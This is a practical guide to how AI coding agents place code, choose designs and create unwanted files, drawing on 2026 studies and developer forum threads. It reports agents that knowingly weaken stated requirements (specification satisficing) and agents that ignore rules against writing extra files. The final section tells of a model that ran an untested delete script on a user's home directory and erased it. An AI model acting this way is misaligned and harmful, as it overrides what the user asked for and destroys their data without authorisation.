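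These experiments concern a library's rules. A project's folder conventions are similar, but nobody tested them. On SWE-bench, the amount of related code an agent read before editing did not predict whether it succeeded. The models may already have known those repositories, or the import links the researchers used may not have identified related code well.

An agent can have the right list of files and still lack information it needs. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, a blog post, reports a test on 21 bug fixes in Jenkins, an automation server with about two million lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 57.1% of the bugs with only the issue description and 61.9% with a full description that included the specific files, a difference of one bug.

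One agent was asked to stop people from deleting a build that was still running. It added a check to the command-line command for deleting builds, which left the other ways of deleting a build unprotected. The check belonged in `Run.delete()`, the function they all share. The agent made this wrong-layer fault even though it had been told which files were relevant. When both models had only the issue description, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 fixed one more bug than Sonnet.

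### When the prompt spells out the layers

If missing facts cause misplaced code, stating the architecture in the prompt should help. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested how well agents work under such instructions. In 80 tasks, agents built the same web service from scratch in one of eight frameworks. Tasks had up to three additional requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets code read and write database records as objects. The layers were much like those of the task service, with separate directories for routes, services, data access and data models, and each layer could depend only on the one below it.

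A suite of 291 checks then tested whether the service behaved correctly. Across the more capable combinations of model and harness, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the tasks with no structural requirements and those with all three. Dente and colleagues report the same figure in the version they are presenting at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026. The fall ranged from 17 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both in OpenHands. When the researchers compared tasks that differed in a single requirement, adding the layered architecture lowered the share passed by 9.1 points, PostgreSQL by 19.3, SQLite by 14.3, and the ORMs by less than two.

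The other models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-235B and Devstral-Small. GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 attempted only 16 of the 80 tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so the drop may be smaller now.

Little of this drop comes from misplaced files. A run scored zero if it broke a structural requirement, but removing that penalty only shrinks the average drop from 30 points to 28. Among runs that passed tests, at most 0.7% broke a structural requirement. Agents given explicit instructions about layers generally created the layers, but more of their code failed to work.

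The architecture check was lenient, however. It required at least three of the four layers to exist as directories and rejected imports from a lower layer to a higher one. It would not detect business logic inside a route. It would also miss `export.py`, because a file at the root belongs to none of the layers.

Another 20 tasks were closer to everyday work. The researchers removed a feature, such as comments, from a layered application and asked agents to restore it. The prompts did not mention the layers. A run counted as a success only if the whole test suite passed.

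| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16.7% | 13.3% |

These rates measure how often the restored feature worked. Dente and colleagues could also have used the original code to check whether each piece was in the right place, but they do not report doing so.

We found no study that directly measures how often agents put new, working code where maintainers would not want it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests the related question of whether agents retrieve the existing files they need for a task. The evidence on placement is therefore indirect, as is the evidence for most of the remedies.

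### Five steps for placing the export

The first step is to open the correct root, which for the task service is the folder that contains `routes/` and `services/`. If the work involves several repositories, the developer can open the one that will change and copy in whatever the agent needs from the others. Checking the directory in the terminal may not be enough. The Cursor user had rules for this check but suspected that the editing tool used a different working directory, so it also helps to check where the agent's first edit ends up.

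Next, the prompt should name the target path, for instance `services/task_export.py` for the logic and `routes/tasks.py` for the web address. This tells the agent where the code belongs, although it did not solve the Cursor user's problem. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* includes a small test on a harder task, with a prompt that named ten target files and described the changes to make. With this prompt, Claude succeeded in two of six runs, up from one, and Codex in three of six, up from two. With so few runs, the improvement could be chance, and the descriptions of the changes may also have helped.

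The third step is to point the agent to a similar file, because a path doesn't show how the new file should connect to the rest of the project. Suppose the service already has `services/task_summary.py`, which prepares a weekly summary. The agent can see from that file which function fetches the tasks and how a route calls a service, which makes it less likely to write a parallel module. The example also influences the design, which the next section covers. None of these studies tested this step separately.

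The fourth step is to ask for a list of intended files before any edit. The whole request might read:

```
Add CSV export of a project's tasks.
Put the logic in services/task_export.py and call it from routes/tasks.py.
Follow the structure of services/task_summary.py.
Before editing, list every file you will create or change and the existing
functions you will call. Then wait for my approval.
```

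If the list includes `export.py`, `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` or a change to the project's dependencies, the developer can object before the agent writes anything. Asking for existing functions also helps show whether the agent has read enough of the code. If it can't name the function that fetches tasks, it should go back and look. The list won't reveal an edit to the wrong lines, and an agent can depart from a good plan, so the developer should compare the final diff with the plan.

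For projects that agents work on regularly, the fifth step is a short module map. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, include "which files house which subsystems" in the knowledge that agents need about a repository. For the task service, four lines would do:

```
routes/        web requests and responses; no business logic
services/      application rules, including exports and summaries
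repositories/  the only code that queries the database
tests/         automated tests, one file per service module
```

Maps have some experimental support. In *Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents*, Jin (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 tasks that required finding code in a Rust project of about 22,000 lines. Each task ran once without a map and once with a map in each of three formats. The maps cut the average number of search steps from 5.2 to between 2.9 and 3.4, a reduction of 33% to 44%. Accuracy hardly changed, with 13 correct answers without a map and 14 or 15 with one.

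In a follow-up with 15 tasks on a project of 43,000 lines, the agent found the right code in 12 tasks without a map and in all 15 with an automatically generated map of about 170 lines. With a hand-refined map of 698 lines it found the right code in 13, but the difference between the two maps is too small to show that the extra length did harm. Jin worked alone, used his own projects and did not choose the tasks at random. The tasks also only involved finding existing code, so the results support using a map to search for code but don't show whether a map helps agents place new code.

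A map also needs updating as the code changes. Five of Jin's 24 tasks failed with every map because the code had moved since he wrote the descriptor. An outdated document is more dangerous if agents trust it over the code, as they did in an experiment covered under "Writing instruction files that agents follow".

If `export.py` already exists, the developer can move it into `services/` with Git, then ask the agent to update the imports and replace any duplicate query with the existing function. Moving the file by hand avoids the trouble the Cursor user had when asking the agent to do it. A search for the old module name will find any import the agent missed. Automatic architecture checks, covered under "Limiting, checking and undoing an agent's changes", can catch some layer violations that a reviewer overlooks.

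## Getting the design the developer would have chosen

An agent can put an export in the right folder and still choose a design the developer would not have chosen, because the request leaves details such as the library open. Complaints about such choices usually fall under misread intent, a label given to about 27% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study.

An agent can fill the gaps in a request in three ways. It can fall back on a default, copy a precedent (existing code that does something similar), or follow the developer's written guidance.

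### When defaults and existing code disagree

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these prevails, in 5,625 trials. Most of them used a small task-management service that the researchers built with Flask, a Python web framework. It had six endpoints (web addresses that other programs can call), three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add a seventh that returned a single task. The researchers picked six details that had two reasonable versions, such as whether to return a task's ID as the number `1` or the text `"1"`, and wrote hidden tests that accepted both versions.

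The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Each setup ran 15 times.

In the first stage, the researchers removed the existing endpoints so that the agents had no example to copy. All four agents had the same preferences, and 359 of 360 runs followed them. The agents preferred the most direct version. For instance, they returned the ID as the database stored it and did not wrap the response in an extra layer.

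The researchers then put the endpoints back, rewritten to use the versions that agents did not prefer. Agents copied the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, without examples to follow, agents had used a lookup table to turn a task's priority into a label in 59 of 60 runs. Once every endpoint used a chain of `if` statements instead, agents never used a lookup table.

The prompt in these trials included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects' contribution guidelines do. The result therefore shows that agents can pick up an unstated convention, but not that they would do so without that instruction.

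The task service has no export code to copy, so the library depends on the agent's default. None of the six details was a choice of library, but Zhu and colleagues cite research by Twist and colleagues which found that language models favour widely used libraries, and pandas is one of those.

### Which example an agent copies

Real projects are rarely so uniform. Zhu and colleagues tested how agents handle mixed conventions by changing one, two or all three of the task files and leaving the project files alone. The last three columns of the table show how many of 60 runs used the version in the changed files.

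| Detail | Changed files | All other files | One changed | Two changed | Three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ID | Text, `"1"` | Number, `1` | 13 (of 59) | 49 | 60 |
| Field names | `projectId` | `project_id` | 7 | 36 | 60 |
| Response | Wrapped in a `data` field | Flat | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| Yes/no fields | `is_completed` | `completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Missing task | Raises an error that shared code handles | Returns the 404 response directly | 27 | 42 | 60 |
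| Priority label | Lookup table | Chain of `if` statements | 27 | 43 | 60 |

Over all six details, 21% of runs used the version in the changed files when there was one such file, 49% when there were two, and 96% when there were three. (In the last row the changed files matched the agents' own preference, which may have helped.)

The project files had very little influence. When the researchers changed all three and left the task files alone, only 13 of 360 runs (4%) used the changed version. In 45 runs with Sonnet on the ID format, the agent had the project files in its context every time and explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 runs, but it still followed the task files.

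The example's influence also depended on which task file contained it. When only the file that lists tasks used `projectId`, 11 of 15 Sonnet runs copied it. When the other two task files used it and the list file did not, no runs copied it. The list file may have had more influence because listing tasks is the closest of the three operations to fetching one, since both only read data. The researchers did not test that explanation. For Opus, the example's location had no clear effect on the one detail they tried.

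A good example elsewhere in the repository may therefore have little influence on the agent. If the task service already exported projects with the `csv` module, an agent adding a task export might read that code and still follow the nearest task file. A developer who wants the agent to copy the project export should name it in the prompt.

### When new code should differ from old code

A team abandoning an old pattern has a harder problem because most of its code still follows that pattern. In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints conflict with the version they wanted. They then tried four prompts on two of the details (the ID and the response format) with two of the agents (Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol).

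| Guidance in the prompt | Runs that worked and used the wanted version |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule with its priority | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule for IDs required the agent to return them as text in the new endpoint, and included the statement that this "takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers". The code example showed the wanted version with no statement of precedence. GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 30 runs. Sonnet followed it in 8 of 15 runs for the response format and in none for the ID. An example without a stated priority is only one more precedent, and here six existing files contradicted it.

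The rule worked equally well in the instruction file, with 60 successes out of 60 there and 60 out of 60 in the prompt.

Every written rule in the experiment came with a statement of priority, so the results don't show whether a plain "return IDs as text" would have been enough. But the statement takes only one sentence, and rules often conflict with existing code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 184 rules about which code may import what, taken from the instruction files of open-source projects. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when developers wrote them. A short reason can help resolve such a conflict. One of the paper's sample rules forbids importing the `moment` library because the team is replacing it, which also explains why old imports remain.

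Zhu's team repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 working solutions they could classify followed the nearest code. For the response format, 355 of 417 working solutions (85%) did so, but in about half of the 417, the nearest code already matched the agents' default. When the nearest code differed from the default, 148 of 210 solutions (70%) followed it, and Sonnet never did in the Go project. Adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

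These were small tasks, each with one contested detail and one rule about it. The trials were numerous mostly because the same few setups were repeated, so the percentages are precise for a narrow situation. A developer adding a real feature faces many such choices at once, and one rule among fifty in an instruction file may have less effect.

### When an agent weakens a stated requirement

An agent may fail to implement a design decision even when the developer has stated it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe cases in which an agent considers an implementation that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

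One of their tasks concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. When some fields fail to convert, a new method called `refine` had to repair them with new data while preserving the fields that had already converted. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Mini-SWE-Agent, first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. It dropped that plan because it would have lost the original error for any failed field the new data didn't cover, although nobody had asked it to keep those errors. It decided instead to merge all the new data into the original input, which could overwrite fields that had already converted. In its reasoning the agent called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and its patch failed two of 69 tests.

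Wang and Zhang found four types of reason. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some of the cases it covers will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or decide that the requirement conflicts with another one. In the task service, an agent told to avoid new dependencies might consider `csv` and then choose pandas, reasoning that most Python developers already have pandas installed. Satisficing may also have caused some of the constraint violations that Tang and colleagues could not explain, since a log without the model's reasoning would show only that the agent ignored an instruction.

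Just before the agent writes code, their remedy, SATISFIX, asks it to report any requirement it has concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and reason. The request is presented as coming from the maintainers who wrote the task and might revise it, so the agent can answer as an adviser without having to regard its choice as a mistake. SATISFIX then withdraws that claim, tells the agent that the task has not changed, and has it check each reported choice against the task before coding.

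This raised the share of DeepSWE's 113 long programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. Two other models gained 3.8 and 5.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna's average cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90.

The advisory role seems to matter. In one run of each version, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49.6% of tasks with the full method and 43.4% with no intervention. It also solved 43.4% when asked the same question without the advisory role, and 44.2% when asked to review its plan for mistakes. The full method solved only seven more tasks than the weakest versions, so the exact ranking could change with more runs.

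When asked, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts are not a rate of broken requirements, because they include cases where the agent was still undecided, and because two AI models labelled the reports and a person checked only the labels they disagreed on.

A developer can use the method without the pretence, because they did write the request and can revise it. Before the agent edits anything, they could ask it which parts of the request it would advise changing, what it would do instead and why. They can then accept each change or keep the original requirement. Wang and Zhang did not test this version.

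### Bloated and tightly coupled code

An unwanted design can also build up from many small choices, as functions grow too long or modules depend too closely on each other. Programmers call these signs code smells because they suggest a deeper problem, even when the code works.

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) had MetaGPT build five applications from scratch at four levels of complexity. MetaGPT is a framework in which several AI agents play the roles of a software team. The prompts asked for modular code, and MetaGPT did split the code into files, but it also concentrated logic in a few "manager" classes, repeated the same calls to outside code instead of creating a shared helper, and scattered related behaviour across files. The researchers call this last pattern a "modular mirage".

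A separate experiment compared models with human programmers on 90 competitive programming problems. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote 11 overlong functions, while the human solutions contained one. With a more detailed prompt that included coding standards and a template, the model's count rose to 13. However, the template required the model to put its core logic inside a single function called `solution`, which could itself lead to long functions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that written guidance fails.

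The evidence from established projects is less worrying. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not, covering the six months before and after adoption. It counted four kinds of architectural smell, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Adoption raised the number of smells by an estimated 1.1%, statistically indistinguishable from no change, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this reflects the extra code and does not mean the architecture improved.

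The margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% in the number of smells to a rise of about 11%. Problems may also take longer than six months to appear. The method measures only which parts of the code depend on which, so it cannot show whether the maintainers wanted a particular design. An unnecessary pandas import would not count as a smell.

Larsen and Moghaddam also cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 repositories, in which adopting Cursor increased code complexity by 41%. They suggest, but have not tested, that agents write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. Part of the reason could be that an agent working on a mature Java project has an existing structure to copy, whereas MetaGPT started with an empty folder.

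### Writing the decisions into the request

The experiments with written rules suggest that developers should list the decisions that matter, state that each one takes priority over existing code, ask for a plan that includes alternatives, and settle any remaining decisions before the agent edits anything.

A decision belongs on the list if it would be hard to reverse or if other people will rely on it. For the CSV export, this includes any new dependency, the column names that users' spreadsheets will expect, and whether a large project's tasks have to fit in memory. The developer can leave the names of internal variables to the agent. A long list has a drawback, since Dente and colleagues found that agents produced less working code as the number of structural requirements grew.

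Teams can make part of the list permanent. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) recommends naming the types of choice that an agent must not make alone, and telling the agent to stop and ask when a task involves one. It also recommends that the description of each pull request (a proposal to merge a patch) list every choice the task left open. This advice is based on philosophical arguments, and the paper acknowledges that the advice has not been tested with software teams.

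The original request for the task service settled nothing about the design:

```
Add CSV export of a project's tasks.
```

A version that settles the library might read:

```
Add CSV export of a project's tasks.
Follow the structure of services/task_summary.py, with two exceptions:
- Use Python's built-in csv module. Do not add pandas or any other dependency.
- Send the file row by row instead of building it in memory.
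These two decisions take precedence over existing code.

Before editing, give me a short plan. List the other design decisions this
request leaves open, with your choice and one alternative for each.
Ask me about any that would be hard to change later, and wait for my answer.
```

The first exception rules out pandas. The second matters if `task_summary.py` builds its whole result in memory, which is fine for a one-page summary. An agent told to follow that file would probably do the same for the export, so the request has to make clear which instruction takes priority.

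The last paragraph covers what the developer hasn't thought of. For example, the agent might find that the database stores due dates in UTC and ask whether the export should convert them to the user's time zone. If every future export should use `csv`, the developer can move that rule to the instruction file.

The wording of the rest of the request may also affect the design. According to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), Konrad and colleagues showed that changing only the wording of a prompt can produce structurally different systems for the same task. Developers who reuse a request that worked well should therefore keep its wording.

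### Getting developers to notice the decisions

A plan helps only if the developer notices the decisions in it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, an editor extension that replaces the usual prose plan with separate decisions. It asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, gives arguments for each answer with links to the relevant code, and collects the answers in a list that the developer can edit. It also writes tests for each decision before it writes the feature.

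Fourteen programmers, eight of them students, tried Aporia on a website for managing academic conferences. Each added one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks left many decisions open. One required rules about who may see which information about a submitted paper but didn't specify them.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in answer to a question. Afterwards, without access to the code, they described how their feature behaved. On average, 4.7% of the behaviours described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. One participant realised during the survey that Claude Code's plan had not dealt properly with the different stages of a submission, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

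The study measured whether programmers knew what the agent had built, not whether they were happy with the design in the long run. But a developer is unlikely to object to a decision they never noticed.

Aporia's questions did not always make people think. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and also added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website had no data on mentoring or funding. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and most paid little attention to the tests. Many participants would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals. The CSV export is small, so the written request above is probably enough.

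### How many questions to allow

Too many questions can cancel out the benefit of asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents that could question a simulated user before starting an underspecified programming task. As the agents asked more questions, their performance often levelled off or declined, while the burden on the user increased.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of clarification as the expected loss without it minus its cost. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent will choose an unwanted library, and that replacing it would take 20 minutes. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so a question that takes one minute to answer saves five. By contrast, suppose the agent has a 50% chance of giving the exported file a name the developer dislikes, and that changing it takes 30 seconds. The expected loss is only 15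 seconds, and a one-minute question would waste time. (The formula assumes that the answer removes the risk completely.)

Some questions are never worth asking. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, marks a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer, and as redundant if the agent has already asked much the same thing.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that models often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves whether to ask. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, and it found more of the necessary ones than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same model. The method suits questions such as which time zone due dates use. It is less likely to raise the choice between `csv` and pandas, since both can produce identical files, so a developer who cares which library is used should still name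 it in the request.

For everything else, the prompt used in *SWE-Clar* (2026) is a useful model. It tells the agent to inspect the existing code first, ask focused questions based on what it found, limit each message to one decision topic where possible, and propose reasonable options. It also tells the agent not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project.

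## Keeping unwanted files out of the repository

A patch with the right structure and libraries can still include files nobody asked for. The task service has two, `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` and the agent's one-off script for testing the export, here called `try_export.py`.

Developers describe four kinds of unwanted file: Markdown summaries and reports, single-use scripts, second versions of existing files, and files left in temporary folders. Most of the descriptions come from threads on Cursor's user forum in 2025 and 2026. These anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often agents create unwanted files, because people post when an agent annoys them and nobody in the threads counted the requests that left no extra files.

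### What developers found in their projects

Markdown reports attract the most complaints. In *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a developer lists five files that Claude Sonnet 4.5 created after one change to a notification system: an overview, a full account of the implementation, flow diagrams, a template reference and a deployment guide. Another user had to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 manually because it kept producing files with names like `FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md`. In one reported session, the agent wrote reports about finished work without having written any code.

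In the thread *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, the original poster had accumulated hundreds of these files, each at least several hundred lines long. The agent also kept existing files up to date, which used more time and paid tokens. The developer eventually deleted them all, though one coworker loved the files and another didn't mind them.

*Why is Claude 4 on Cursor suddenly creating new files for EVERYTHING* describes an agent creating unwanted scripts in a Cursor version from August 2025. When the developer asked for updated documentation, the agent wrote a Python program to update it. When the developer changed direction, the agent created a second version of the file instead of editing the first. Cursor's staff tried the Sonnet 4 models in several modes and could not reproduce the problem.

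Files in temporary folders are easier to miss because they are outside the repository and don't appear in diffs. In the thread *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) complains that agents had filled his machine's disk by leaving gigabytes of data in `/tmp/`. His attempt to clear it up went badly wrong, as described below.

The posters mostly blame Claude models, especially Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. One of them used Opus 4.5 daily and had not seen the problem with that model. They disagree about whether Cursor is at fault. The developer with hundreds of Markdown files said Claude Code did not produce them when running the same model. But two people in the thread about scripts had seen stray files in Claude Code, and another user reported Markdown files from GitHub Copilot and Rovo Dev.

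### Which rules worked

Telling the agent not to create files often failed. In a bug report from October 2025 in *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, a developer had a rule never to create `.md` files automatically but got five from a single request. Another user told the agent to stop writing `.md` files and got `.txt` files instead. A third user's rule only made the agent delete each file after writing it, which still wasted tokens. The developer with hundreds of files had rules that Cursor attached to every request, but the agent usually didn't follow them.

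One user reported stopping the unwanted files with two rules, which together banned all documentation, changelog and summary files and any summary of the changes. Cursor's staff, who called the behaviour a known issue with Claude models, recommended using a rule to forbid summary files and ask for a brief summary in the chat instead.

The staff's version seems better to try first. The agent that switched to `.txt` still had a summary to deliver, and the developer had forbidden only one format. Asking for the summary in the chat gives the agent a place to put it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also recommends, as a general rule, telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do.

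### Why agents create these files

Agents use some of the files to carry a plan or a half-finished test from one request to a later one. Anthropic says that Claude may use new files, particularly Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad", and that this can improve the outcome of coding tasks. For work that doesn't fit in one context window, it recommends keeping progress notes in a file such as `progress.txt`.

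Some developers want these files too. In a guide from the cancer research centre Fred Hutch (2025), a researcher calls detailed planning documents his "#1 game-changer" and finds a complete plan in a Markdown file far more useful than Claude Code's planning mode. Working memory is a good explanation for why an agent writes plans, notes and scripts that it opens again, but a poor one for why it writes five reports after finishing, unless a later session reads them.

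Another possible cause is training. If the people or models that grade answers prefer work with a full write-up, a model could learn to add one every time. Users have the impression that Claude adds write-ups more often than other models in the same editor. Training could explain this, but so could any other difference between the models, equally well. We found no test of the training explanation.

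The evidence for harness instructions is somewhat better, although it concerns scripts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent wrote a script nearly the same as an earlier one 0.43 times per task in Claude Code and 2.54 times in Mini-SWE-Agent. Claude Code mostly repeated inline code that it ran once and never saved, whereas Mini-SWE-Agent also saved the near-copies as files.

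The OpenCode and Claude Code prompts both told the model never to create files unless they were absolutely necessary, while Mini-SWE-Agent's had no such rule. The rule could plausibly explain the difference, but Hu and colleagues did not test this by removing it and rerunning the tasks. The harnesses also differ in their editing tools. Mini-SWE-Agent makes the model edit files through shell commands that give little feedback, and the model often responds by writing its own editing scripts. A Cursor user similarly noticed that stray files seemed to appear after a tool had failed repeatedly.

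None of this shows that Cursor's own prompt asks for documentation. The developer with hundreds of files concluded that it did after asking the model and getting a reply about a "hardcoded" pattern. But a model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so the reply isn't evidence of what the prompt contains. Developers can more easily check their own rules. Cursor's staff advised doing this because an instruction to write documentation sometimes gets into them by accident.

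### What the model makers advise now

In August 2025, Anthropic suggested telling the agent to remove any temporary files, scripts or helper files at the end of the task. Its current guidance, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, includes the same prompt. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to over-engineer, including by creating extra files, and provides a longer prompt to discourage this. In its GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI advises developers to be explicit with coding agents about reuse, tests and acceptance criteria. A developer could make "no new files except those in the plan" one of the criteria.

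Newer models may need fewer of these rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The earlier rules included "Don't create planning, decision, or analysis documents unless the user asks for them". In the new prompt, Anthropic tells the model to match the surrounding code and leaves the rest to the model's judgement.

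Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but this is the company's own claim, and a coding evaluation might not detect a stray report. The models can still add other clutter. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions that the model occasionally creates Git backup branches that nobody requested. The guide recommends giving the model a place for notes, which can be just a Markdown file, and telling it not to save what the repository or the chat already records.

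Sonnet 4.5, the model that users blamed most, is now deprecated, so the forum complaints are weak evidence about current models. We found no count of unwanted files that would show whether current models are better.

### Files on disk and files in the patch

A summary on one developer's disk is only a nuisance, but once somebody commits it, everyone on the project gets a copy, and later agents may read it as if it were current.

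*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from GitHub Copilot CLI and found that scratch scripts and debugging output almost never remained in them. This is compatible with the forum posts because benchmarks measure only the patch. Each patch covers one task and leaves out temporary folders such as `/tmp/`, while a developer's clutter builds up over weeks of different requests.

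Documentation stays in the patch more often. On SWE-bench Verified, it made up 13% of the extra edits, which include all changes to test files and any other change the task's tests did not need. That is roughly one documentation edit for every three patches. The figure is a poor measure of unwanted summaries because it also covers changes to existing documents and counts a new 500-line report as a single edit.

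### Workarounds and their drawbacks

Asking the agent to put its summary in the chat takes little effort. The request should rule out files of every format, given what happened with `.txt`. The agent may ignore the request, and a summary in the chat may be lost during compaction or when a new session starts. Anything that colleagues need to know should go in the pull request description.

The next measure is to allow one scratch folder and one documentation folder, since a complete ban on new files can lead an agent to write the same throwaway code repeatedly. Hu and colleagues gave agents seven general principles, including one to save scripts and revise them instead of writing similar ones. On 200 further tasks, near-duplicate scripts fell by 55% with Claude Code and by 66% with the same main model in Mini-SWE-Agent, but hardly changed with Qwen-3.5 Plus. The agents received all seven principles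 at once, so the effect of this one alone is uncertain.

A scratch folder gives the agent one place to keep its scripts. Nobody has tested how reliably agents stay inside one. Moving a script there can also break its imports, because Python looks for modules in the script's own folder. For example, `try_export.py` can import from `services/` when it is at the repository root but not when it is in `scratch/`. Running it from the root with `PYTHONPATH=. python scratch/try_export.py` fixes this.

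*How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (Solmaz, 2025) proposes a documentation workflow called SimpleDoc. `AGENTS.md` contains an instruction to read `docs/HOW_TO_DOC.md` before creating any documentation. The detailed rules are in that second file so that they stay out of the agent's context when it has no document to write. New documents go in `docs/`, with a date and a lowercase name in the filename, such as `2025-12-22-an-awesome-doc.md`, and the author's name in a header. General files such as `README.md` are exempt. A setup command can move existing documents into the folder and rename them, and its `--dry-run` option previews the changes.

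Solmaz calls the problem "100% solvable" with this instruction but reports no test. The workflow also organises documents more than it prevents them, so a project could end up with hundreds of neatly dated reports. It works best together with the request for summaries in the chat:

```
Summarise your work in your final message, not in a file of any format.
Keep temporary scripts and notes in scratch/. Revise an existing script
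instead of writing a new version of it.
Before creating documentation, read docs/HOW_TO_DOC.md.
When you finish, list any leftover files. Do not delete them.
```

An agent can still ignore these lines. The section "Limiting, checking and undoing an agent's changes" covers hooks that block new files in the wrong place.

Adding `scratch/` to `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should ignore, helps prevent accidental commits of the folder's contents. But ordinary Git listings then leave those files out, so old scripts are easy to forget. Some search tools also skip ignored files, so an agent may not find a script it wrote last week. Ignoring patterns such as `*_SUMMARY.md` throughout the project is less useful, because it catches only the names someone anticipated. One Cursor user's list of hated file names included `READY_FOR_DEPLOY.md` and `FINAL_STATUS.md`, neither of which this pattern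 matches.

Before committing, the developer should list the new files. The right command depends on where the files are:

| Where the file is | How to list it |
|---|---|
| In the project, not yet added to Git | `git status --short --untracked-files=all` |
| In an ignored folder | `git status --short --ignored --untracked-files=all` |
| Already committed on the current branch | `git diff --name-only --diff-filter=A main...HEAD` |
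| Outside the repository, for instance in `/tmp/` | Git cannot list it |

The third command matters when agents commit their own work, because the first command then returns nothing. The third works as written if the main branch is called `main`. The list only helps if someone reads it, which becomes tedious when a large feature adds dozens of legitimate files.

The last precaution is to preview a deletion before running it. This takes a few seconds, but it protects the developer only if the real command deletes exactly what the preview listed. A script that works out its targets while running can delete different files the second time.

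### A clean-up that deleted a home directory

In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable to deal with the gigabytes of files in `/tmp/`. The plan was to give each agent its own part of the folder and have a script clear that part later. Some agents stay open in a terminal for a week, so Fable added code to detect active agents and postpone their clean-up. Guillemot told Fable the code felt over-complicated.

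Fable responded by starting an adversarial review of its design, which Guillemot had not requested. During the review, Anthropic's safety classifier twice switched the work to a less capable model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that if `/tmp/` contained a symbolic link (a pointer to a file or folder elsewhere), the clean-up could delete the data it pointed to. The model therefore wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp/`. To prove that the script was safe, the model ran it on Guillemot's home directory, which the script deleted.

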